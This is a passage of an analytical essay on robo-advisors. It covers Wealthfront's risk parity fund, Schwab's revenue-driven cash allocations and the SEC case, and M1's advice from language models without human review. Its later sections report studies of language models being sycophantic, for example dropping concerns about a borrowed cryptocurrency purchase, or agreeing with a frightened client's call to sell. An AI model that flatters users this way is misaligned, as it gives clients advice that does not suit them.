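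The fund initially charged 0.50% a year, which shocked clients used to cheaper funds. In April, Wealthfront halved the fee to 0.25%. By then it had moved about $500 million of clients' money into the fund, according to InvestmentNews' *Wealthfront cutting costs on its risk parity mutual fund* (2018).

The fee did not include the cost of borrowing. The fund borrowed through total return swaps, in which a bank pays the fund the return on an agreed portfolio and the fund pays the bank interest on that portfolio's full value. For the backtest, Wealthfront assumed an interest rate 0.75 percentage points above the return on short-term government debt. InvestmentNews added this to the fee and put the total cost at 1%. Wealthfront's spokesperson objected that every strategy has operating costs and that adding them to the fee was misleading.

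If anything, 1% was too low for the backtest. The swap in the backtest covered about 2.3 times the investors' money on average, so the extra 0.75% came to about 1.7% of that money each year. The projected benefit already allowed for this cost, and Wealthfront said banks had offered it better terms. InvestmentNews' *Wealthfront has courted controversy with risk-parity fund* (2019) reports that the fund paid 0.55 to 0.65 percentage points above Libor, then a standard interbank rate, on its bond holdings for part of 2018. But a client who saw only the fee would have had a poor idea of how much the fund had to earn before it helped them.

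### Losses, complaints and liquidation

The fund lost more than 9% between 29 January and mid-May 2018. The columnist Jason Zweig pointed out that Wealthfront kept moving clients' money into it. The firm was doing so gradually to limit clients' tax bills, and had told some clients that the fund did not suit them because the tax would be too high.

By October the fund had fallen 8.65% since February, while a similar fund from the investment firm AQR had fallen 2.55%. InvestmentNews' *Wealthfront risk parity fund accused of underperforming* (2018) quotes Aria Haghighi, a Facebook engineer and Wealthfront client, who complained that the firm had opted clients into its own fund and asked whether it could "at least have it work". Micah Hauptman of the Consumer Federation of America, who had already criticised the automatic enrolment, accused Wealthfront of putting its fees ahead of its clients.

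Wealthfront's spokeswoman, Kate Wauck, replied that judging a long-term strategy over such a short period was "a fool's errand", and that the two funds aimed for different levels of volatility. She was right that eight months proved little, but the difference in volatility targets explains little of the gap. AQR's fund aimed for 10% and Wealthfront's for 12%, which alone should have led Wealthfront's to lose about 3.1%, only half a point more than AQR's. InvestmentNews suggested another reason: Wealthfront held energy stocks where other funds typically used commodity contracts.

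The fund gained about 11% in the first five months of 2019 but was still down about 5% since its start. It nevertheless grew to $1.3 billion, according to *You Won't Have WFRPX To Kick Around Anymore* (2024), and remained in some of Wealthfront's recommended portfolios for more than five years after that. On 4 November 2024 the firm announced that it would close the fund. Wealthfront's *Important Updates Regarding the Risk Parity Fund* says the liquidation was complete by 16 January 2025.

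Wealthfront again chose the portfolio for clients who took no action. It moved those with standard portfolios to a version without the fund. For those who had customised their portfolios, it replaced the fund, which had used swaps and borrowing for seven years, with three index funds that it considered similar in aims and risk. It put 60% of the money in American stocks, 20% in American bonds and 20% in emerging-market bonds.

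The fund lost 9.4% in total, or 1.4% a year, from 22 January 2018 to 17 January 2025 with dividends reinvested, according to MyPlanIQ's *Wealthfront Risk Parity Fund (WFRPX)*. A client with $20,000 in the fund throughout would have ended with about $18,100. Someone who joined after the first 9% loss would have roughly broken even.

The investments that the fund replaced varied with the client's risk score, so any comparison is rough. The white paper's portfolio for a risk score of 8 held 35% in American stocks, which about doubled over those seven years. Even if the other 65% had earned nothing, $20,000 in that portfolio would have grown to $27,000. On this cautious estimate, the fund cost the client almost $9,000. It trailed the investments it replaced by nearly six percentage points a year, although it was supposed to beat them by 1.25.

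### The same score with different risks

In one sense Wealthfront did not override anyone's risk preference. Clients kept their risk scores, and the mean-variance rule allows a new investment that offers a better return for the same variance. Portfolio managers sometimes have to change funds, and few clients would want to approve each change. Wealthfront (2025) has clients agree that it may revise their investment plan in line with the information they have given, and that it may have conflicts of interest, which it discloses, involving its own products.

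But a risk score expresses a client's attitude to risk in a single number, which leaves out what the fund added: borrowed money, contracts with banks, and a heavy reliance on bonds to offset stocks. A client could be comfortable with 12% volatility from ordinary index funds and still not want to reach it that way. Wealthfront knew this mattered, and warned in the small print of its launch announcement that investors should not buy the fund unless they understood the risks of derivatives (contracts such as swaps), were willing to take a high degree of risk, and intended to monitor the investment actively.

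Wealthfront could not establish through automatic enrolment that a client met these conditions, and someone who never noticed the change was not monitoring it actively. Two weeks was a short time for people who seldom looked at their accounts. Wealthfront had said in 2016 that only about a third of its clients logged in during the market correction of August 2015. Many clients probably stayed in the fund without ever deciding to, as the British experiment also suggests.

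The poor results do not prove that the decision was bad. American stocks did unusually well in those years, which made almost any diversified strategy look worse, and a respectable body of research supported risk parity. Some specialists welcomed the fund. Rodrigo Gordillo of ReSolve Asset Management thought it would make clients' portfolios more resilient, although he questioned whether Wealthfront's team had the experience to run it.

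Wealthfront had weak grounds for enrolling clients automatically, given what it knew in February 2018. The projected gain was small and uncertain, the strategy was hard to understand, and a Wealthfront subsidiary collected the management fee, worth $2.5 million a year on $500 million in assets at the original rate. Wealthfront could have let clients opt in instead. By its own estimate, a client with $100,000 who did not opt in would have missed out on at most $250 a year.

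## Schwab's cash allocations: a departure that paid the firm

Wealthfront's clients could see a new fund and its fee in their accounts, and had two weeks to refuse it. The brokerage firm Charles Schwab earned money from its robo-advisor in a less visible way. Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, which opened in March 2015, charged no advisory fee but kept between 6% and 29.4% of each portfolio in cash. Schwab's own bank took in that cash and profited from lending it.

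### How the cash earned money

Schwab moves the cash in each portfolio into deposit accounts at its bank, a transfer called a sweep. The bank lends or invests the money, pays the client interest and keeps the difference. If it earns three percentage points more than it pays, a $100,000 account with 10% in cash brings in $300 a year before the bank's costs, the same as a 0.30% advisory fee.

Schwab had other sources of income. Just before the launch, InvestmentNews' *Schwab 'robo-adviser' bets big on cash and 'smart' beta* (2015) listed payments from outside fund managers and from the trading firms that handled clients' orders. The portfolios also contained Schwab's own funds, which charge fees.

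The bank's income depended on how much cash the portfolios held. Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's director of enforcement, said this amount was "decided by how much money the company wanted to make". According to Charles Schwab Investment Management's *Disclosure Brochure* (2025), the brokerage sets the cash percentage for each strategy, and the revenue its bank expects to earn is one of the factors it considers. The investment management subsidiary then designs the rest of the portfolio around those percentages to meet a return objective and a risk target. A mean-variance calculation would normally set the cash percentage together with the other holdings, and would set it to zero if other assets served the client better.

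### What the SEC found

In June 2022 the SEC charged three Schwab subsidiaries over what they had told clients between March 2015 and November 2018. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab said in its disclosures that the amount of cash was determined by a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" and that it would seek "optimal return[s]". But Schwab's internal analyses showed that, under most market conditions, holding the cash would reduce clients' returns without reducing their risk. Schwab advertised the service as having no advisory or hidden fees, and did not tell clients about this effect on their returns.

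The subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million, made up of a $135 million civil penalty and about $52 million in disgorgement (giving up improper gains) and interest. The money was to go to the affected clients. Schwab settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the evidence.

The legal findings were narrower than Grewal's description of the conduct as "egregious" suggests. The SEC's summary of the case lists violations of two sections of the Investment Advisers Act, neither of which requires proof of intent to deceive. The charges concerned disclosure, advertising and compliance procedures. The SEC did not object to a firm holding cash for its clients or earning money from it, if the firm told them the truth about both.

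### Schwab's case for cash

Schwab defended the design on the day of the settlement in its *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC Related to 2015-2018 Disclosures* (2022). The company said that it had built the service to help clients weather volatile markets, and that any sound strategy includes cash. It presented the cash as a fair exchange, since clients who let Schwab hold some of their money this way paid no advisory fee. It added that it had corrected the disclosures years earlier.

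In 2015 Schwab had given more technical reasons for holding cash. It said that investors who dislike risk need some defensive assets, and that its research found cash fluctuates less than alternatives such as short-term bonds and gold and has a low and stable correlation with other investments. James Osborne, a financial adviser quoted by InvestmentNews, replied that most people already have cash elsewhere. Someone with $30,000 in a savings account and $100,000 at Schwab holds 23% of the total in cash before Schwab adds any. A 10% cash allocation raises that to 31%, which may be far more than suits the person's attitude to risk.

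The defence looked strongest in 2022, when American stocks fell 18.2% and bonds 13%. Schwab had the second-best result that year among the robo-advisors that the investment firm Condor Capital tracks, according to InvestmentNews' *Controversial cash allocations in Schwab's robo protected clients in 2022*. Both the cash and Schwab's choice of stock funds contributed. But one such year does not contradict Schwab's internal analyses, which concerned most market conditions.

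The *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios Review*, on a comparison site that may earn commissions, cites results for one real account with 60% in stocks. The account beat a benchmark that included a 0.30% fee in the year to March 2026, but trailed it over three, five and eight years. The reviewer links the longer shortfalls to cash. The account also held about half its stocks outside the United States, well above the average for its competitors. This could explain part of the shortfall, since American stocks did unusually well for much of the period.

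Schwab has also argued that a portfolio with cash and no advisory fee would beat one with a cash-like fund and a fee in nearly all scenarios, according to InvestmentNews' *Charles Schwab makes its case for using cash in its automated portfolios*. That is probably true, but it compares Schwab with a competitor that holds just as much in cash or something similar, and the dispute is about whether clients should hold that much.

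### An illustration: $10,000 in cash or a 0.30% fee

Suppose that a client has $100,000 at a service like Schwab's, with 10% in cash. A competitor holds no cash and charges 0.30%, or $300 a year. The cost of the cash is

return forgone = $10,000 × (return on the investments it replaces − interest on the cash).

The two services cost the same when the investments that the cash replaces earn three percentage points more than the cash. The first two rows of the table use assumed returns, and the others use market returns from InvestmentNews and from Charles Schwab's *Q3 2026 Schwab Intelligent Portfolios & Market Performance* (2026). All the interest rates are assumed. A minus sign means the cash left the client better off.

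| What the cash replaces | Return | Interest on cash | Return forgone in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% stocks and 40% safe assets, in a period of growth | 5.5% | 1.5% | $400 |
| Bonds that pay two points more than cash | 3.5% | 1.5% | $200 |
| 60% stocks and 40% bonds, in 2022 | −16.1% | 0% | −$1,610 |
| 60% large American stocks and 40% Treasury bonds, year to September 2026 | 8.9% | 3.2% | $570 |
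| Treasury bonds only, year to September 2026 | −1.4% | 3.2% | −$460 |

In the first row, the client gives up $400 to save a $300 fee, but the cash also lowers the share of stocks from 60% to 54%, so the client bears less risk. Under the mean-variance rule, a client for whom 60% is the best share loses the equivalent of only about $20 a year by holding 54%. By that standard, the client is much better off with the cash than with the fee, if the cash earns the full risk-free rate. For each percentage point the bank pays below that rate, the client loses another $100.

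The SEC's finding was about clients who earned less without taking less risk. This can happen when a firm fixes the cash first and then adjusts the other investments to reach its risk target. The client keeps about 60% in stocks, and the cash mainly replaces bonds, as in the second row. The client then forgoes $200 for very little extra safety, but that is still $100 less than the competitor's fee. So the cash could have lowered returns at the same level of risk, as the SEC found, and still left some clients better off than at a firm that charged a fee. Without accurate disclosure, clients could not judge whether they were among those better off.

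Cautious clients were the most likely to lose from the exchange, because Schwab kept the largest share of their money in cash. With 29.4% in cash, the cost reaches $300 a year when the investments that the cash replaced earn about one percentage point more than it does, compared with five points more for a client with 6% in cash.

### What outsiders could see

The cash allocation was public before the launch. A month earlier, Shidler's *Schwab tells the SEC its robo-advisor has a 30 basis-point fee* (2015), published in the trade publication RIABiz, examined Schwab's filing with the SEC. (Thirty basis points are 0.30%.) The headline also mentioned large cash holdings at Schwab's bank, and according to the article's summary, as much as 30% of a client's assets could go there. A Schwab spokesperson replied in the comments that 30% was the extreme, suited to someone who would need the money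 for a child's college costs within a few years, and that most long-term investors would hold much less.

In March 2015 InvestmentNews calculated from the disclosures that an aggressive 30-year-old might hold about 7% in cash and a more conservative 65-year-old 15%. It also reported that the cash would be a major source of revenue for Schwab. An attentive reader could therefore have learned how much cash the portfolios held, where it went and that Schwab profited from it.

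Outsiders could not see how Schwab had set the percentages, or that its own analyses predicted lower returns at the same level of risk. They could have noticed the extra cash by comparing the portfolios with competitors', but Schwab had an explanation ready, and financial professionals can reasonably disagree about how much cash is prudent. Only the company's internal records could show that revenue had driven the decision. The SEC can demand such records, but it brought its case more than seven years after the launch.

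### The remedy and the service in 2026

The SEC censured the three subsidiaries. Two of them also had to stop violating the Act's antifraud provisions and hire an independent consultant to review their policies on disclosure, advertising and marketing. None of these terms required Schwab to hold less cash or give up the income from it.

The cash levels have hardly changed since 2015. Charles Schwab's service page, *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios*, gives three sample portfolios. An aggressive 30-year-old holds 6.9% in cash, a 40-year-old saving for college holds 10.5%, and a retired 65-year-old holds 15.0%. The first and last figures are almost the same as those InvestmentNews found that year. The 30-year-old has 88% in stocks and only 3.1% in bonds, so she holds more than twice as much cash as bonds. The *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios Review*, citing a Schwab brochure from June 2026, gives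 a maximum cash allocation of 30% for the most cautious clients.

Schwab now offers clients better interest terms. Each month it sets the rate on their cash to match the yield on one of its government money market funds, which invest in very safe short-term debt. The rate was 3.21% in June 2026, according to Charles Schwab's *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios Sweep Program*. Clients therefore earn about as much as they would in a comparable safe investment, although the bank can change the method with 30 days' notice. Schwab is also much franker. Charles Schwab Investment Management states in its brochure that the service "is not free of charge", that the cash lowers performance in some markets, and that Schwab has a conflict of interest because its bank earns more when clients hold more cash and receive less interest.

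The standard service was still running in October 2026. It has gathered more than $80 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Schwab Becomes Latest Brokerage to Scrap Robo Service*. Schwab scrapped a premium version with human planners, which cost $300 at the start and $30 a month. InvestmentNews' *As Schwab shutters hybrid robo* (2025) reported that this version would close in the first quarter of 2026.

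### Caution that pays the firm

In the cases about recessions, the firm wanted its clients to hold more risk than they had asked for. Schwab's cash allocations went against clients' interests by reducing risk, which a client would probably have taken for prudence. A client who said on the questionnaire that they disliked losses, and then found 15% of the portfolio in cash, had good reason to think the software had followed their answers. Even from good results, they could not have worked out why the firm held the cash, since cash protects a portfolio in a year like 2022 whatever the motive.

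How a firm earns money also affects which client requests it has a reason to question. A firm that charges 0.25% of assets initially receives the same fee whether the client holds stocks or cash. Schwab's bank earns more from cautious clients because their portfolios hold more cash. If it makes two percentage points on that cash, a $100,000 account brings in $138 a year with the 30-year-old's portfolio and $300 with the retired client's. Schwab therefore has a financial reason to let frightened clients move to a safer portfolio without discussion after a market fall. Its 2026 market commentary nevertheless urges clients not to react to short-term market movements.

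Cash that a firm allocates to earn revenue could also mislead software that infers risk aversion from past portfolios. With the market figures used earlier for periods of growth, a client with 60% in stocks appears to have a γ of about 4.6. If the firm's cash has reduced the share to 54%, the same client appears to have a γ of 5.1. A new adviser that relied on this estimate would mistake the effect of the old firm's business model for the client's own risk aversion.

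Charles Schwab's *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios Sweep Program General Terms and Conditions* (2024) states that the robo-advisor's portfolios in most cases hold a larger share of cash than a similar strategy from Schwab or another company, because the robo-advisor's clients pay no fee. If the cash reflected only clients' attitudes to risk, the share would not depend on how they paid.

Schwab's sweep is mandatory, so a client who would rather pay 0.30% and hold less cash has to use a different service. Schwab could instead let clients choose between a fee and the extra cash. Ally Invest offered such a choice, but placed clients in the version with more cash by default. A fairer design would show clients the expected cost of each version in dollars and have no default.

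## M1 Advisor and advice from language models without human review

The Chicago investing platform M1 launched M1 Advisor on 6 October 2026. Clients type questions into a chat, and language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to answer in ordinary language) recommend what to buy, sell or keep. No employee takes part in the advice, whereas Schwab's staff set the cash percentages and Betterment's staff decided when to halt trading.

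### A registered adviser with no human advisers

M1 Advisor belongs to M1 Advisory Services, which is registered with the SEC and owes clients the same fiduciary duty as a human adviser. M1's *Investment Advisory Agreement* (2026) allows it to use language models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, and to replace them without telling clients. M1 accepts fiduciary responsibility for its investment advice whichever technology produces it. Staff can explain how the system works and fix faults, but they may not write or change advice for an individual client. They check samples of answers, and unusual patterns can trigger a human review, but nobody approves an answer before the client sees it.

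The firm registered under the SEC's internet adviser exemption, which covers firms that give advice only through an interactive website. The firm would break that condition if a human adviser phoned frightened clients with advice.

Cohen (2026), in *M1 Advisor bets AI can serve clients wealth managers turn away*, reports from a filing dated 1 October that the firm had $1.48 billion in 11,400 accounts, or about $130,000 per account, and 14 employees. M1 charges no advisory fee until the end of 2027. M1's *Form CRS Customer Relationship Summary* (2026), a regulatory document from July, allows a fee of up to 0.20% a year, but M1 told Cohen that this wording came from an early draft and no longer applies.

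M1 Advisor cannot place trades or move money, so it cannot keep a client in stocks against their wishes, but it can persuade them to stay invested or agree that they should sell. Its affiliates would profit from a sale. Clients must use M1 Finance, a broker under the same ownership, which receives payments from trading firms for sending them orders and can earn interest on uninvested cash. Some of that cash goes to an affiliated bank. M1 discloses these conflicts, states that M1 Advisory receives none of the broker's revenue, and says it does not recommend holding cash to benefit its affiliates.

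M1 Finance has profited from a default before. FINRA (2023), the American brokerage industry's regulator, found that the broker had automatically enrolled more than 1.5 million customers in a programme that lent out their shares, without taking reasonable steps to check that this was appropriate for them. M1 received over $12.5 million from the programme.

M1 warns that its system may invent plausible facts, and tells clients to verify any that matter to a decision. Its chief executive, Brian Barnes, told Cohen that M1 is "the fiduciary, whichever model is underneath". He said M1 was responsible for advice that was wrong because the firm had failed the client, but not for an investment that simply fell in value.

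According to Cohen, the start-ups Astor and Era also use AI instead of human advisers, and Range plans to replace the advisers it has. Origin's *AI vs Human Financial Advisors*, a marketing piece, describes a design in which language models interpret the question, conventional software does the arithmetic, and a compliance program checks every answer. Such a check could catch a wrong sum or a forbidden product, but it could catch an unsuitable portfolio only if somebody had defined what suits the client.

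### From a risk score to a conversation

M1's clients still fill in a questionnaire about their risk tolerance, financial capacity, goals and time horizon. In the chat they can add details that a risk score cannot record, such as job cuts at their employer or a hope to buy a house next year. But M1 warns that the system may not retain earlier discussions, so a client who mentioned the job cuts in June may need to mention them again in October or add them to the profile.

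A conventional robo-advisor stores a risk score that the firm can look up after a dispute, whereas a language model's recommendation only implies a level of risk aversion. With an excess return of 10% and a volatility of 20%, advice to hold 60% in stocks implies a risk aversion (γ) of about 4.2, and advice to hold 40% implies 6.25. If a client received both in the same week, nobody could tell from the answers alone whether the difference came from the model's estimate of the client's risk aversion, its market forecast, or the wording of the question.

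The models also have their own attitudes to risk. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models a portfolio task. All of them avoided risk, but to different degrees, and their preferences shifted with how the researchers presented the task. Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) could give a model a particular attitude to risk. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* gave leading models the same portfolio problem in 21 countries, using each country's language. The advice varied by model but hardly at all by country. When M1 changes models, its clients could therefore receive advice to take more or less risk even though nothing about them has changed.

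### How closely the advice follows the client's answer

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) asked GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 to build portfolios from 20 products for 1,000 invented client profiles. They then fitted a simpler statistical model to the results to find which facts about a client predicted the portfolio. Stated risk tolerance generally accounted for 57% to 88% of the weight, and income for very little. The largest version of GPT-5.4 used more of the facts than the other models did. When the models had to search the web first, the portfolios became more diversified, but those from all three GPT-5.4 versions also became more alike across clients.

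Ross and Lo consider this a failure of personalisation, because suitability also depends on age, income and time horizon. But the one-period mean-variance rule uses only one fact about the client, γ, so a robo-advisor that followed it strictly would do even worse on this test. The models behaved much like a robo-advisor with a short questionnaire. A client who has explained their whole situation in a chat may wrongly assume that all of it affected the advice.

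Relying so heavily on one answer also makes the advice unstable, because people often answer differently the next time. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a survey that asked American households in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they would take, with four possible answers. Of the people who replied both times, 41% changed their answer. The researchers described 800 of these households to seven models, once with each answer and with every other fact unchanged. The models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, Mistral Large 4, Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

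The recommended share of stocks moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, about as much as it changes in the earlier formula between a γ of 4 and 5. For households whose answer changed, it moved by 24 to 35 points, or up to $35,000 on a $100,000 account. Asking a model the identical question twice moved the share by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. M1 warns its clients about this smaller variation. The share moved most for clients under 40, by 20 points compared with 10 for those aged 60 and over. Barnes says M1 is building for people who are often in their 30s and 40s.

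The 2008 financial crisis happened between the two interviews and probably changed some people's preferences. But the swing was about as large, at 11 to 18 points, when Bakshi and colleagues used ratings that 171 people in Basel and Berlin gave six months apart with no crisis in between.

To judge how far the advice should move, they used a standard formula for noisy measurements:

weight on a new answer = (reliability − share predicted by other facts) / (1 − share predicted by other facts).

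The reliability is the correlation between the two years' answers, 0.47. Facts such as age and wealth predicted 21% of the variation in answers. The weight is therefore (0.47 − 0.21)/(1 − 0.21), or about a third, so when a client's answer moves by one level on the scale, an adviser should change its estimate by a third of a level. The models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as this justifies. These ratios assume that when a model is told to treat the answer as very reliable, its advice shows how far it would change the portfolio for a real difference in attitude. The ratios would be lower if the answers were more reliable than the survey suggests.

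By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had overtaken GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Greater capability may not reduce the swings, because they come from following a noisy answer faithfully. None of these studies tested M1 Advisor, which adds its own rules and account data to the models it uses.

### Correcting the answer or asking about it

Bakshi and colleagues tried two ways to steady the advice when a client's answer moved by one level. In the first, they told the model that answers to the risk question were unreliable. In the second, the adviser asked the client about the difference, and a scripted client replied either that they had picked the wrong answer or that the change was deliberate. These are averages for the seven models and 200 households:

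| Method | Movement after a mistaken answer | Response kept when the change was deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Advise at once | 33.5 points | 100% |
| Warn the model that answers are unreliable | 17.8 points | 52% |
| Ask one clarifying question | 1.9 points | 112% |

As a side effect, the warning raised the recommended stock share from 4% to 22% for clients in the main sample who had said they would take no financial risk. This is troubling because one line of instructions that clients never see overrode their stated preference. A firm could add such a line with good intentions and describe it as a correction for noise.

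The clarifying question worked far better, but the test was easy because the scripted replies were clear and honest. The question separates slips from deliberate changes, but a frightened client's request is usually deliberate, so the client would say yes if asked whether they meant to choose less risk. The adviser would still need to ask what had changed in the client's life and whether they expected to feel the same in six months.

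### Caution after safety training

Developers train language models to be harmless, helpful and honest, which could make them too cautious with money. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, fine-tuned a small open model, Mistral 7B, on examples of all three qualities. Most of its answers about its own attitude to risk were neutral before the training, and 98% were risk-averse afterwards. It stayed cautious even when the researchers instructed it to prefer risk. The result may not apply to commercial models, because Mistral 7B is now very old and the researchers chose it partly because it had received little such training.

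Later evidence is mixed. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) found that models trained to follow instructions fitted standard formulas for risk preference better than models also trained on human ratings, whose choices were often more complex or inconsistent. King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) summarises a study in which 190 professional advisers and nine language models each chose among seven portfolios for the same ten fictional clients. Most models were more cautious than the advisers, but some newer ones took more risk, and one version of GPT-5.2 came close to the advisers' overall pattern.

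Following the most cautious model's recommendations, £100,000 would grow to an estimated £189,100 over 20 years, compared with £230,700 for the average human recommendation. Baeckström and Matkovskyy conclude that the caution reduced risk only slightly, but this depends on their market assumptions. In the November 2025 version of the study, they assumed that moving one portfolio down the scale lowers the annual return by about one percentage point and volatility over ten years by only about 0.35 points. In the earlier example with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, giving up one point of return reduces volatility by two points, so choosing the safer portfolio might be sensible for a client.

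Current models also adjust their advice for both cautious and risk-tolerant clients. When Bakshi and colleagues varied the risk rating from 0 to 10 for the same 100 households, the average share of stocks rose by 48 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model. At a rating of 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any household, regardless of age or wealth. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) found that a language model recommended about 65% in stocks on average to simulated savers, with the share declining after about age 45. Very cautious advice today is therefore more likely to result from a client's very cautious answer than from a model's fixed tendency to recommend few stocks.

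### Agreeing with a frightened or excited client

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives an example in which a user plans to borrow $50,000 to buy cryptocurrency. The model first raises concerns. When the user replies that they have done their research and only want help finding a good interest rate, the model drops its concerns and suggests lenders. A better reply would have respected the user's right to decide but examined the plan before helping with the loan.

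In *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) tested language models on financial tasks with known correct answers. Performance fell only slightly or modestly when users contradicted the right answer, but most models failed when the researchers supplied information about the user's preferences that pointed to a wrong one. An adviser with a stored client profile uses this kind of information.

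Making a model more stubborn could do harm. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) cites research in which suppressing sycophancy also weakened models' proper response to new evidence. In advice about risk, the right response depends largely on what the client is disputing. Suppose a client writes, "Stocks will keep falling, and I can't stand another loss." The adviser should not accept the forecast just because the client sounds certain, but the client knows more than the model about their own preferences. A good adviser would disagree with the forecast and still take the request for less risk seriously, but a test that counted every change of advice as sycophancy would penalise that response.

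Clients may not notice when an adviser agrees too readily. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) reports a user study in which people seemed insensitive to the quality of the advice and preferred an extroverted persona that gave worse advice. M1 could therefore learn little from high satisfaction scores about whether its answers are sound. M1 acknowledges the problem in *What is an AI financial advisor?* (2026), which lists "behavioral coaching in a downturn" among the things software does poorly.

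### Who answers for one bad recommendation

Suppose a client who will retire in 20 years has $130,000 at M1, with 60% in stocks. Stocks fall by 20%, leaving the client with $62,400 in stocks. The client writes that the market is obviously going lower. M1 Advisor agrees and recommends selling everything, and the client does. Stocks then rise by 15%, so the client misses a gain of $9,360.

The later rise does not make the advice bad. It was bad if it did not suit the client on the day, for instance because the model accepted a forecast it had no basis for and ignored the 20-year horizon. If the client had also mentioned losing their job, selling some of the stocks might have been right. Each party has different evidence on this:

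| | What it could know | What it would struggle to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Client | The conversation, the profile and the loss | Which model and hidden instructions produced the answer |
| M1 | The profile, account data, instructions and model version, if it keeps them | Why the model gave this answer and not another |
| Model's supplier | How it trained and changed the model | Whether the advice suited a client it knows only through M1's request |
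| SEC | Any records it demands, across all clients | A general failing, from one conversation |

The client has the advice in writing, which is an advantage over someone who got bad advice by phone. But repeating the question later would prove little, since M1 may have changed the model and even the same model can give a different answer. M1's agreement requires disputes to go to private arbitration, where the client would have less access to documents than in court. The client also cannot join a class action, although similar answers to hundreds of other clients might be the best evidence that the system was at fault.

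M1 could also argue that the $9,360 is a lost profit, for which the agreement generally excludes liability. The client would then have to show fraud, gross negligence, or a material breach of the agreement or of M1's fiduciary duties, which the exclusion does not cover. Another clause makes clients cover M1's losses from inaccurate information they provide, unless serious misconduct by M1 was the main cause. It is hard to say when an answer about risk is inaccurate, because 41% of people change theirs within two years.

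The supplier has no advisory relationship with the client, and whether M1 could recover money from the supplier would depend on a contract between the two companies. M1 disclaims responsibility for a decline in service that its suppliers cause and that it cannot reasonably control, except where the law requires otherwise. Barnes's statement makes that defence hard to use when the advice itself is bad. M1 chose the model, wrote the instructions and decided to operate without human advisers, so it is reasonable for the client to claim against M1.

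The SEC could require M1 to produce its records and then look for a pattern in them. As the Schwab case showed, this can take years, and it does not guarantee that a particular client will recover a loss.

### What testing, logs and human review would add

Barnes told Cohen that M1 scores every new model or version for accuracy, suitability and compliance before release. To cover the failures described above, those tests should present the same client with two different risk answers, and a client who pushes back with a forecast, a preference or a new fact. Cost is no obstacle, since Bakshi and colleagues paid about $98 for the 47,264 requests in their main audit and its checks, and they published their code.

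To reconstruct the recommendation to sell, an investigator would need logs of the client's request and profile, which any careful robo-advisor would keep, as well as the exact model version, M1's hidden instructions, the account data the model received, and any compliance check the recommendation passed. Even a complete log would not show why the model agreed with the client, but M1 could use it to run the same request many times. If the model recommended selling everything in 90 of 100 runs, the fault would be systematic, but if it did so in only two, the fault would be a rare error that testing might easily have missed.

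Having people review every answer would defeat the purpose of a cheap service, but M1 could reserve review for large changes. Suppose that in a crash 5% of its 11,400 accounts received a recommendation to cut stocks by more than 20 percentage points. At 20 minutes each, the 570 reviews would take 190 hours, or a week's work for about five people. That is a heavy but not unreasonable load for a firm with 14 employees. A reviewer could hold back an answer and have the system ask the client another question. This would probably fit M1's rule against staff changing advice better than rewriting the answer would.

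### Human advisers as the comparison

Defenders of AI advice can fairly reply that human advisers are biased too, and tend to recommend portfolios like their own. Baeckström and Matkovskyy surveyed 190 professionals, who on average held 41% of their own portfolios in stocks and reported that their clients held 28%. Advisers whose own share of stocks was one standard deviation higher reported client shares that were, on average, 0.3 of a standard deviation higher. The language models showed no such tendency when the researchers left the adviser's personal details out of the instructions.

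Human advisers also respond less than language models to what clients tell them. Bakshi and colleagues cite one study in which a language model was about three times as sensitive to stated risk tolerance as professional and lay advisers, and another in which human advisers often gave similar portfolios to clients with different profiles. A human may therefore give a client steadier advice partly because the human pays less attention to what the client says about risk.

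Human advice is also expensive. King's Business School estimates that, after a typical fee of 1% a year, the average human recommendation would produce £190,300 over 20 years, almost the same as the most cautious model without a fee. Many people with modest savings cannot get a human adviser at any price, so their realistic alternative to M1 is a general chatbot or no advice. *AI Financial Advice* cites industry surveys suggesting that more than half of adults in the United States and Britain have already used language models for guidance on personal finance. Compared with users of an unregistered chatbot, M1's clients at least have a firm with legal duties and a record of its fees and conflicts.

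In the *Newsweek* article *Money machines*, Printz (2026) argues for human advisers, citing their accountability and experience in volatile markets. The article relies mainly on people in the industry, who have an interest in the answer. Greig and colleagues' Vanguard research offers some independent support, since the more attentive advisers kept more of their clients after losses.

The advisers in Baeckström and Matkovskyy's survey had an average of 39 clients each, whereas a fault in M1's system, as in any robo-advisor, could affect all its accounts at once, in this case 11,400. But M1 can test before a crash how its system answers a frightened client and correct it for everyone, which no firm can do with its human advisers.
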